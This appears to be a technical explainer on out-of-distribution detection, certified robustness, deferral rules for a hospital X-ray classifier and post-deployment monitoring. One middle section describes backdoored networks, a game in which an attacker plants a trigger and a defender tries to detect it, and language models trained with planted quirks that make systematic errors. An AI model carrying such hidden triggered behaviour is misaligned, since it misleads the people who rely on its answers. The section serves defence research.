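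On CIFAR-10, the designer has to give up some ordinary detection to get guaranteed detection. The stand-in images included some objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, so a network that becomes unsure about those objects also becomes unsure about ID images. Applying the limit only to the 80% of stand-ins that were easiest to certify reduced this conflict. Plain outlier exposure had a higher ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100, at 92.4%, but a search for misleading images lowered it to 11.0%.

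The small loss in accuracy is surprising because certified classifiers usually lose a lot. A CIFAR-10 classifier was only 71.2% accurate when trained with the same interval method to keep its answers correct under slightly smaller changes. Certified detection loses less accuracy because it restricts the network only around OOD images. But this leaves ID images unprotected, so someone could still alter a picture of a known insect to trigger a false alarm.

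The guarantee still depends on the choice of OOD images. A certificate covers every small change to one picture of a letter, but each picture needs its own certificate. A designer can estimate how many future anomalies will have useful certificates only by assuming that they resemble the ones in the test.

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines the two kinds of guarantee by joining a certified ID/OOD classifier to an ordinary classifier. This limits confidence both near OOD images and far from the data, with almost no loss of accuracy.

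### Averaging over random noise

Intervals become too wide in very deep networks, but random smoothing works with any network. The detector makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, scores them and uses the median score. *Detection as Regression* (2020) recommends the median because a few extreme scores can distort an average.

The guarantee follows from the noise alone. Two similar images produce noisy copies with similar distributions, so their scores can't be distributed very differently, whatever the network computes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the standard bound for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Applied to a detector, it means that if a share h of the noisy copies of x score above the threshold, then for any image within distance r of x the share is at least

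Φ(Φ⁻¹(h) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The median stays above the threshold as long as this share is over one half, which is true whenever r < σ × Φ⁻¹(h).

With σ = 0.1 and h = 95%, the guaranteed Euclidean distance is 0.164. If all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, each can change by only 0.003. Covering all changes of up to 0.01 per value, as in the interval experiments, would require a guaranteed distance of 0.554. All but about 1.5 in 100 million noisy copies would then have to score above the threshold, and confirming this would take around 200 million copies of each image.

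More noise extends the guaranteed distance, but it also hides anomalies. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) calls this a major limitation, since noise can cover up the defect in a damaged part. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) tries to reduce this problem by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before scoring it, and can compute certificates for standard OOD detectors. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) adapts smoothing to time series such as sensor readings, and certifies a detector against distortions in timing.

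Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, measured how much the noise worsens detection. Their method, ROSS, takes the median score across 25 noisy copies of each input and adds a bonus for familiar-looking inputs whose scores stay stable. The table gives its AUROC on CIFAR-10 when an attacker alters the OOD images to make them look familiar.

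| Noise (σ) | Unaltered images | Changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value | Changes of up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 50.5% |

At the highest noise level, the detector is hard to fool mainly because it no longer detects much. Against the larger changes, even the best score is barely better than guessing, although without smoothing the same score fell to 3.5%.

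These results are experimental and have no certificates, so a better search for misleading images might lower them. Smoothing with 25 copies could certify very little anyway. Even if all 25 scored above the threshold, a designer could be 95% confident only that h is at least 89%. At σ = 0.1, this guarantees a distance of 0.12, about half a brightness level per pixel value on the usual 0–255 scale.

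The stability bonus is based on the hypothesis that noise changes the scores of OOD inputs more than those of ID inputs. This was true on CIFAR-10, where instability alone had an AUROC of 70.5%. But its AUROC was 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, so OOD scores were more stable than ID scores there. On ImageNet, the complete method was only 0.03 points better than the median score alone.

### Why strong claims about detection deserve suspicion

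A designer might instead want to protect ID images by flagging any that someone has altered to change their label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this is equivalent to classifying the altered images correctly, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the size of the changes. Many researchers had thought that detecting the altered images was easier.

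Suppose a detector labels an original image x correctly, and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. We can turn it into a classifier that never abstains and is correct on every version within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it flags the image, search for any image within ε/2 that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

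The search must succeed, because the original image is within ε/2 of the perturbed one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search would take far too long with a real neural network, so the construction isn't a practical classifier.

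An engineer can still check whether a claim about detection is plausible by halving the distance in the claim and comparing the result with the best known robust classifier. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the published results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30%. Results in the paper that introduced the Mahalanobis score, also among the 12, implied at least 81% accuracy where the best classifier reached 59%.

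These detectors could in theory be breakthroughs, because the implied classifiers are allowed unlimited computing time. Tramèr doubts it, since current robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. A simpler explanation for the reported results is that most of the papers tested their detectors only on fixed sets of altered images, and other researchers later defeated several of them. Some of the detectors' designers may not have meant to claim worst-case robustness.

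Certified results, which can't be overestimates, fit the theorem closely. The best certified detector handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of up to 8/255, and the best certified classifier handled 39% correctly under changes of up to half that size.

The theorem applies only to altered versions of images that have a correct label. A leaf has no correct label among the 54 species, so the theorem doesn't rule out easily obtained certificates, like those of Bitterwolf and colleagues, for OOD inputs.

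### Looking at how the network reached its answer

An adversary who can alter the network doesn't need to alter the input. For example, someone could secretly train an insect classifier to label one particular photograph of a pest as harmless. The photograph may be ordinary, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs may miss it.

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed looking for unusual computation instead, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The designer starts with a trusted set of inputs on which the network is known to behave normally. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines an anomaly as an output that comes from internal mechanisms the network doesn't use on those inputs. By this definition, a blurry stonefly is normal if the network recognises it by its gills as usual, but a clear one is an anomaly if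 the network names it because of a mark in the corner of the picture. The motivation is that people find it increasingly hard to check the answers of capable models, which may respond to things their supervisors don't know about.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a simplified version of the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game answer yes or no:

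1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and a function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks an input x\* from D, called the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function f\* from the class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must tell which.

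The defender gets a complete description of the function and random examples from D. The trigger also comes from D, so any detector that examines only the input has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even with a perfect density model.

The trigger has to be random and unknown when the attacker chooses f. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already behaves oddly at x\* and then remove the oddity, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

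With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension d of the class. It approaches 100% exactly when ε becomes very small compared with 1/d.

The defender wins by relearning the function from small samples. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it was given, then uses them to predict the answer at the suspicious input. The sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ, so the change usually doesn't affect the labels. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the given function's answer.

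With enough repetitions, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs on which the attacker can change the answer. If d is 1,000 and the attacker can change one answer in a million, this bound is 1.5%. If the attacker can change one in 10,000, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters. If d were a billion, the guarantee would be useful only if the attacker could change far fewer than one answer in 15 billion.

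Computing time is a more serious obstacle, because the best strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, then an efficient defender can win too. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all programs up to a reasonable size. The attacker in this proof changes the function's output on only one of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. A defender with unlimited time would almost always catch this change from the function's description, but the attacker can scramble the program so that nobody can find the change in a reasonable time.

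Decision trees are a more hopeful case. A decision tree runs a series of yes-or-no tests on an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to count the tests run on the suspicious input and raise an alarm if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and an alarm goes off when an input's path through a tree has more than 20 questions. A random input reaches any particular leaf at that depth with probability below 1 in 2²⁰, so false alarms occur less than 0.1% of the time. Let a be the number of questions on the trigger's path through the original tree, and b the number on its path through the altered tree. The two trees must disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all these questions, which is at least 1/2^(a+b) of all inputs. If the attacker can change the output on fewer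 than one input in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), a + b must be more than 40. Because the trigger is random, a is almost certainly at most 20, so b must be more than 20, which sets off the alarm.

This defence is much faster than learning the tree, because it uses no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once. It is also an example of what a mechanistic detector could be, in a case simple enough to allow proofs. The detector measures something about how the function computed its answer, rather than how the input looks. Nobody has found an equally simple measurement for neural networks.

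Researchers have therefore tried various measurements on language models with planted quirks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models trained to answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. Its detector applies simple classifiers to the activations in every layer, fits a bell curve to their outputs on Alice's easy questions, and measures how far the outputs on a new question are from that curve, using the Mahalanobis distance. The test was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, because in practice people may be able to verify only the easy answers. Using hard questions makes the task harder, since they can cause unusual activations even when the model answers honestly.

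Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors that used many different internal features and scores. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think these methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that higher-stakes uses require better detection and better testing.

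The 2026 paper on functional attribution has a clearer reason for its choice of measurement, influence functions, which estimate how two examples depend on the same parameters of a network. An input that the network handles in the usual way should depend on the same parameters as some of the trusted examples, while this connection should be weak if a planted behaviour produced the answer. The defender needs only the finished network and the trusted set, and doesn't have to know how the network was trained. But the trusted set must be free of the planted behaviour, or the detector will treat that behaviour as normal, just as a document detector treated memos as normal when some slipped into its normal data.

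## Which design choices can theory settle today?

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that gives each chest X-ray one of several diagnoses, or defers it to a radiologist when the diagnosis would be too doubtful. Someone has to decide which images count as doubtful, which score to use to identify them, where to set the threshold, and how the hospital will notice if the system stops working.

### What a wrong answer costs

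Consider only ID images at first, from patients, diseases and scanners like those in the training data. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier's diagnosis of image x is wrong. Suppose that deferring an image costs £10 of a radiologist's time and a wrong diagnosis costs £200 on average. Answering then has an expected cost of £200 × e(x), so the hospital should defer whenever e(x) is above 5%. This is Chow's rule, which dates from 1970:

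defer x if e(x) > cost of deferring / cost of an error.

Suppose that out of 1,000 X-rays, 800 have an error probability of 1%, 150 have 10% and 50 have 40%. If the radiologist makes no mistakes, the expected costs are as follows.

| Images deferred | Wrong diagnoses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | £8,600 |
| The 50 most doubtful | 23 | £5,100 |
| The 200 most doubtful (Chow's rule) | 8 | £3,600 |
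| All | 0 | £10,000 |

A hospital that can't quantify the harm of a wrong diagnosis could instead limit the share of images it defers, or the error rate among the images it answers. Paplhám and colleagues point out that all these versions of the problem have the same solution, a threshold on e(x). If some mistakes are worse than others, the expected harm replaces e(x). The theorem therefore gives the form of the rule, but the hospital sets the threshold by weighing errors against deferrals.

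The theorem assumes that the designer knows e(x). Designers usually estimate it as one minus the top softmax probability. If an overconfident network gives an estimate of 4% for the 150 images whose true chance of error is 10%, the rule will accept all of them. The hospital can check for this by comparing the estimated and actual error rates on labelled X-rays.

Deferring also helps only if the radiologist can do better, and some X-rays are ambiguous to everyone. Paplhám and colleagues therefore split the expected error into the part that even the best possible classifier would make and the remainder, called the regret. Suppose one image has an error probability of 30%, of which 28 percentage points are unavoidable, and another has 20%, of which 2 are. Chow's rule defers the first image before the second. But a radiologist who sees only the same image can remove at most 2 points of error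 from the first and up to 18 from the second.

If a designer limits both the error rate and the average regret, the best score is provably a weighted sum of the two parts, with at least as much weight on the regret. This hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 images with about 50 human labels each, because total error and regret gave almost identical rankings of the images (a correlation of 0.99). On one set of plant photographs, where the networks had learned from the full spread of human labels, the fourteen methods ranked in nearly unrelated orders on the two goals (a correlation of 0.25). A hospital could check which case applies to it by having several radiologists read the same sample of X-rays.

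### Mistakes or unfamiliar images?

Chow's rule doesn't cover an X-ray of a disease that was absent from the training data. Lu and colleagues warn that a medical system without out-of-distribution (OOD) detection will mistake unknown diseases for known ones. A hospital could add an OOD detector to address this, and some researchers argue that it should judge any detector by the classifier errors the detector prevents.

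Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, show how hard it is to decide which images are OOD under covariate shift. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Any cutoff between ID and OOD on this brightness scale is arbitrary, but anyone with the labels can check whether the classifier's answer is wrong.

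They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every OOD image and no others, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In most of their tests it missed more than 7% of the errors, even when the OOD images all belonged to new classes. It would miss a much larger share at the hospital, where unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 X-rays show an unknown disease and the classifier is 95% accurate on the other 9,900. The classifier gets all 100 of the unknown cases wrong and 495 of the others. A perfect OOD detector catches only the 100, so it misses 83% of the errors.

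Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the same case in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and compare scores from several fields whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. Their preferred measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible thresholds. It depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a method can't score well by making the classifier produce extra errors that are easy to detect.

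One test used CAMELYON, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue in which the classifier looks for tumours. These results are for a pretrained transformer.

| Score | Images like the training data | Images from a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.009% | 6.3% |
| Maximum logit | 0.013% | 6.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.12% | 9.5% |
| Softmax averaged over 50 random versions of the network | 0.005% | 30.4% |

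The last of the four methods did best on familiar images but by far the worst at the new hospital. No method consistently beat the maximum softmax probability across all the datasets. Scores designed for OOD detection did best when the new images belonged to clearly different classes.

Jaeger and colleagues also found a bug that no theory of detection would have predicted. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, and when a network is very confident, many of its probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC for distinguishing correct and wrong answers from 94.9% to 85.9%. Using 64-bit numbers solves the problem.

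The softmax score's lead over other confidence scores doesn't make it safe. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) tested a range of confidence scores on four biomedical tasks under many kinds of distribution shift. None reliably prevented silent failures, which are wrong answers that the confidence score fails to flag.

There is still a good case for keeping OOD detection as a separate target. The classifier can never be right about a disease it has no label for, so it gets every image of that disease wrong, and the hospital has no past examples of these errors to test with. Even a correct diagnosis may be luck if the image is unlike anything in the training data. The response should also differ, since a doubtful X-ray needs a second reader, while a run of unfamiliar ones may mean that a scanner is broken.

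The two kinds of failure also produce different signals in a network. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how well each score separates correct answers from mistakes, and each of these from OOD images. The table gives average AUROCs over 56 networks trained on ImageNet. The GRAM score compares statistics of the features in many layers with those seen in training.

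| Score | Correct ID against mistaken ID | Correct ID against OOD | Mistaken ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

GRAM is useless for detecting a classifier's errors on in-distribution (ID) images, but those errors don't interfere with its detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. The softmax score is good at detecting ID errors but often fails to distinguish them from OOD images. An engineer who judged GRAM only by the ID errors it caught would therefore reject a good OOD detector.

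The European aviation regulator EASA also distinguishes between monitoring a system's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The paper proposes a monitor for the internal representation that discards a prediction if the internal features the network is known to rely on are missing. A prediction can fail this check even when the image looks normal and the network's confidence is high.

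### A rule for both

The hospital doesn't have to choose, because a theorem gives the best way to combine the two targets. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best rule adds the probability of a mistake to a multiple of the likelihood ratio r(x). In terms of the hospital's costs, it should defer x if

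e(x) × cost of an error + o(x) × (cost of answering an unfamiliar image − cost of deferring) > cost of deferring,

where e(x) is the error probability if x is familiar, and o(x) = r(x) × π/(1 − π) is the odds that x is unfamiliar when a share π of all images are. Without unfamiliar images this is Chow's rule, and without mistakes on familiar images it is the likelihood-ratio test.

Suppose 1% of images are unfamiliar and answering one costs £200, the same as any other wrong diagnosis. If an image shows no sign of being unfamiliar, it is worth deferring only when its error probability is above 5%. If an image is certain to get the right label when familiar, it is worth deferring only when its likelihood ratio is above 5.2. An X-ray with an error probability of 3% and a ratio of 3 is below both thresholds, but its two terms are £6 and £5.76. Together they exceed the £10 cost of deferring, so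 the hospital should defer it.

Narasimhan and colleagues also show why the softmax score alone isn't enough for this. Suppose an X-ray has a 15% chance of showing pneumonia and an 85% chance of showing a new disease. A classifier trained only on the known diseases divides all the probability among them, so it gives pneumonia 100% confidence. For an X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia, 40% of tuberculosis and 10% of the new disease, it gives pneumonia 56% confidence. A rule that defers the images with the lowest softmax scores would therefore defer the second image before the first, although the first is much more likely to show the new disease.

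The rule still needs r(x), which depends on images the hospital hasn't seen. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can learn the combined task from ID data alone. It proposes estimating the rule from ID data plus an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, such as the hospital's incoming X-rays.

When Narasimhan and colleagues had only ID data, they replaced the ratio with an existing OOD score, and they tested two such scores on ImageNet. The combined rule beat the plain softmax score on five of eight OOD datasets when the OOD score measured how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. It lost to the softmax score on all eight when the OOD score measured the total size of the features. The theorem specifies how to combine the softmax and OOD scores, but only an experiment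 can show whether the OOD score is good enough to include.

### Predicting the best score from the network

No score is best in every case, so it would help if an engineer could choose one by measuring a property of the hospital's network. Accuracy is the simplest candidate, because more accurate classifiers have often been better detectors.

Krumpl and colleagues tested this with 21 detectors on their 56 networks, which all had the same design (ResNet-50) and the same training images but different training methods. More accurate networks tended to have higher AUROCs up to 76.2% accuracy, which the original training method reaches (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Most of the networks below 76.2% had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, so the positive correlation may partly reflect that training instead of accuracy.

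The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the choice of either alone. ASH, ReAct and a similar method called SCALE performed at or near their best on the network trained the original way, which is probably the one their designers used. These detectors depend on the size of the activations, which newer training methods change. Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics for networks with unusual training.

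GRAM, which Krumpl and colleagues give as an example of a dependable score, shows how much such advice depends on the test. It ranked second of the 21 detectors in their study, but 18th of 21 in Mondal and colleagues' results on the standard ImageNet benchmark. Krumpl and colleagues had added handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and synthetic images to the usual OOD data, which may explain part of the difference. The hospital would have to judge whether its strange images will look more like a blank exposure or a rare disease.

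**Neural collapse** allows a more detailed prediction. It is a pattern that appears in a classifier's last layer late in training, when the features of each class gather tightly around their mean. The class means end up the same distance from the overall mean and equally far from each other, so three class means would lie in directions 120° apart as seen from the overall mean. The weights for each class also line up with its mean.

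A short calculation shows why this might affect the choice of score. Let z be an image's features and μₖ the mean of class k, both measured from the overall mean. In a fully collapsed network, ignoring constant terms, the logit is ℓₖ = c(z · μₖ) for some positive c. The squared distance to the class mean is then

‖z − μₖ‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖μₖ‖² − 2ℓₖ/c.

Since every μₖ has the same length, the closest class is the one with the largest logit, and the distance score differs from the maximum logit only through the length of z. In a network that has collapsed less, the two scores can differ in many other ways.

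Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested whether neural collapse predicts which scores work. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on four sets of small photographs, using three training methods, and compared 22 scores. They also grouped the OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance in the feature space of CLIP, an image and caption model.

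Scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting mistakes on ID images for both kinds of network. On convolutional networks, the energy and maximum logit were strongest for near OOD images, while scores based on class means or decision boundaries were strongest for more distant ones. On transformers, which had collapsed much less, scores that measure how badly the main feature directions reconstruct an input did well instead. The scores also tended to rank similarly on networks with similar collapse measurements, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70.

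They then trained a simple program to shortlist scores using eight measurements of collapse. It learned from one convolutional design, VGG-13, and made predictions for another, ResNet-18, without any OOD data for the ResNet-18 networks. The table shows how far the best shortlisted score fell short of the best of all 22, using a measure of accepted errors averaged over thresholds.

| Choice of scores | Near | Middle | Far |
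|---|---|---|---|
| Best single score for all networks | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist predicted from neural collapse | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist reduces the shortfall by 55% to 80% compared with the best single score. But each shortlist contains about eight scores, and its result is that of whichever score turns out best. A random shortlist judged the same way achieves more than half of the improvement. Neural collapse clearly adds information, but the engineer would still have to choose among about eight scores.

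The prediction also fails where the hospital is most likely to need it. It was about as good as a random shortlist on fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say that their measurements would need new versions for images with several labels, which are common among chest X-rays. They also suspect, but haven't tested, that scores based on logits would get worse first when some classes are rare, because the weights of rare classes tend to merge.

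The kind of failure a detector targets may matter more for choosing a score than the network's geometry does. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that no score beats the softmax baseline across all the failures in Bungert and colleagues' medical tests, while feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark for OOD detection. A hospital that wants to catch both kinds of failure therefore has some experimental support for using both a softmax score and a feature-based score in the combined rule.

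Whichever detector designers choose, they could try fitting it only to the training images that the classifier gets right. Guérin and colleagues found that one simple detector then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

### How do scores derived from theory perform?

We might expect scores derived mathematically to do better than those found by trial and error. One of the strongest derived scores is Mondal and colleagues' information-theoretic score, which reshapes each feature with a function made of three straight segments. These are its average AUROCs over the near and far sets of the OpenOOD benchmark.

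| ID data | Mondal and colleagues' score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 92.2% (nearest neighbour) |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.0% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 89.6% | 90.1% (ASH) |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 89.0% | 88.7% (ASH) |

No other method ranks as high on all four datasets, so this one is a useful choice for a designer who can't test many scores. But its gain over the best rule of thumb was at most 0.3 points, and nearest-neighbour distance, which involves no assumption about the shape of the OOD distribution, did better on both CIFAR datasets.

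The tuning makes these results harder to interpret. For ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues set the function's seven parameters using 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets. The benchmark's rules allow this, but a hospital would not have a sample of its future anomalies to tune on. In separate ImageNet tests, they tuned the function on random noise instead, and it still had the lowest FPR@95 among comparable methods, at 35.8% for a ResNet-50. For a transformer it was 67.7%, meaning the detector accepted about two thirds of the OOD images as normal.

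They also tested the ImageNet detector on covariate shifts without retuning it. Its average AUROC was 71.2%, second among all the methods, but results ranged from 86.7% for one kind of adversarial attack to 54.0% for pictures from one image generator. AUROC was 84.7% for corrupted images, such as blurred ones, and 58.1% for new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. The low AUROC on new photographs may not be a fault, because a hospital, for example, wouldn't want an alarm for every new batch of ordinary X-rays. The hospital would have to decide whether it wants one for a blurred X-ray, and the derivation of the detector's score doesn't include that choice.

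### Setting the threshold and checking it in use

The combined rule gives a threshold, but that threshold is right only if the estimates of e(x) and r(x) are correct. It is safer to treat the result as a score and set the threshold from data. Researchers offer little guidance on how to do this. Jaeger and colleagues complain that studies often neglect this step, and Guérin and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on each test. A hospital could find that threshold only if it already knew which images were errors.

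The conformal method uses held-out in-distribution images to provide a guarantee on false alarms, whichever anomaly score the detector uses. To measure mistakes on familiar images, the hospital can test the system on labelled X-rays that were not used in training or in choosing the threshold. If the system answers 299 of them and gets them all right, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its answers are wrong, because a system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 299 right. If it gets three wrong, the hospital needs about 775 answered images to reach the same conclusion.

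Both guarantees assume that future X-rays come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. They also require the images to be independent, so the hospital should use one X-ray per patient. When the first assumption fails, error rates can rise sharply, as they did at a new hospital in the CAMELYON results. Neither guarantee limits how many unknown diseases the system will diagnose as known ones.

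The hospital may instead set the threshold by how many images its radiologists have time to read. If they can read only 10% of the images, the system can defer the 10% with the highest scores to them. But if a faulty scanner spoils 30% of one day's images, the classifier will still diagnose at least two thirds of the spoiled ones. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance on a second limit, at which it stops using the classifier.

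An OOD detector can't be the only check on these assumptions. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that small changes in how a scanner produces images can make a classifier less accurate without triggering a distance-based alarm. Comparing error rates between recorded patient groups can also miss the problem, because clinical records may not include the image property that causes it.

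The hospital can measure the error rate directly if a radiologist reads a random sample of the X-rays the system has answered. Suppose 2% of its answers are normally wrong and the radiologist checks 300 each month. About six should be wrong, and an alarm set at 11 or more errors would go off by chance in about 4% of months. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off in the first month about two thirds of the time, and within two months nearly 90% of the time. The sample must include images on which the classifier was confident, because no other part of the system will catch errors on those images.
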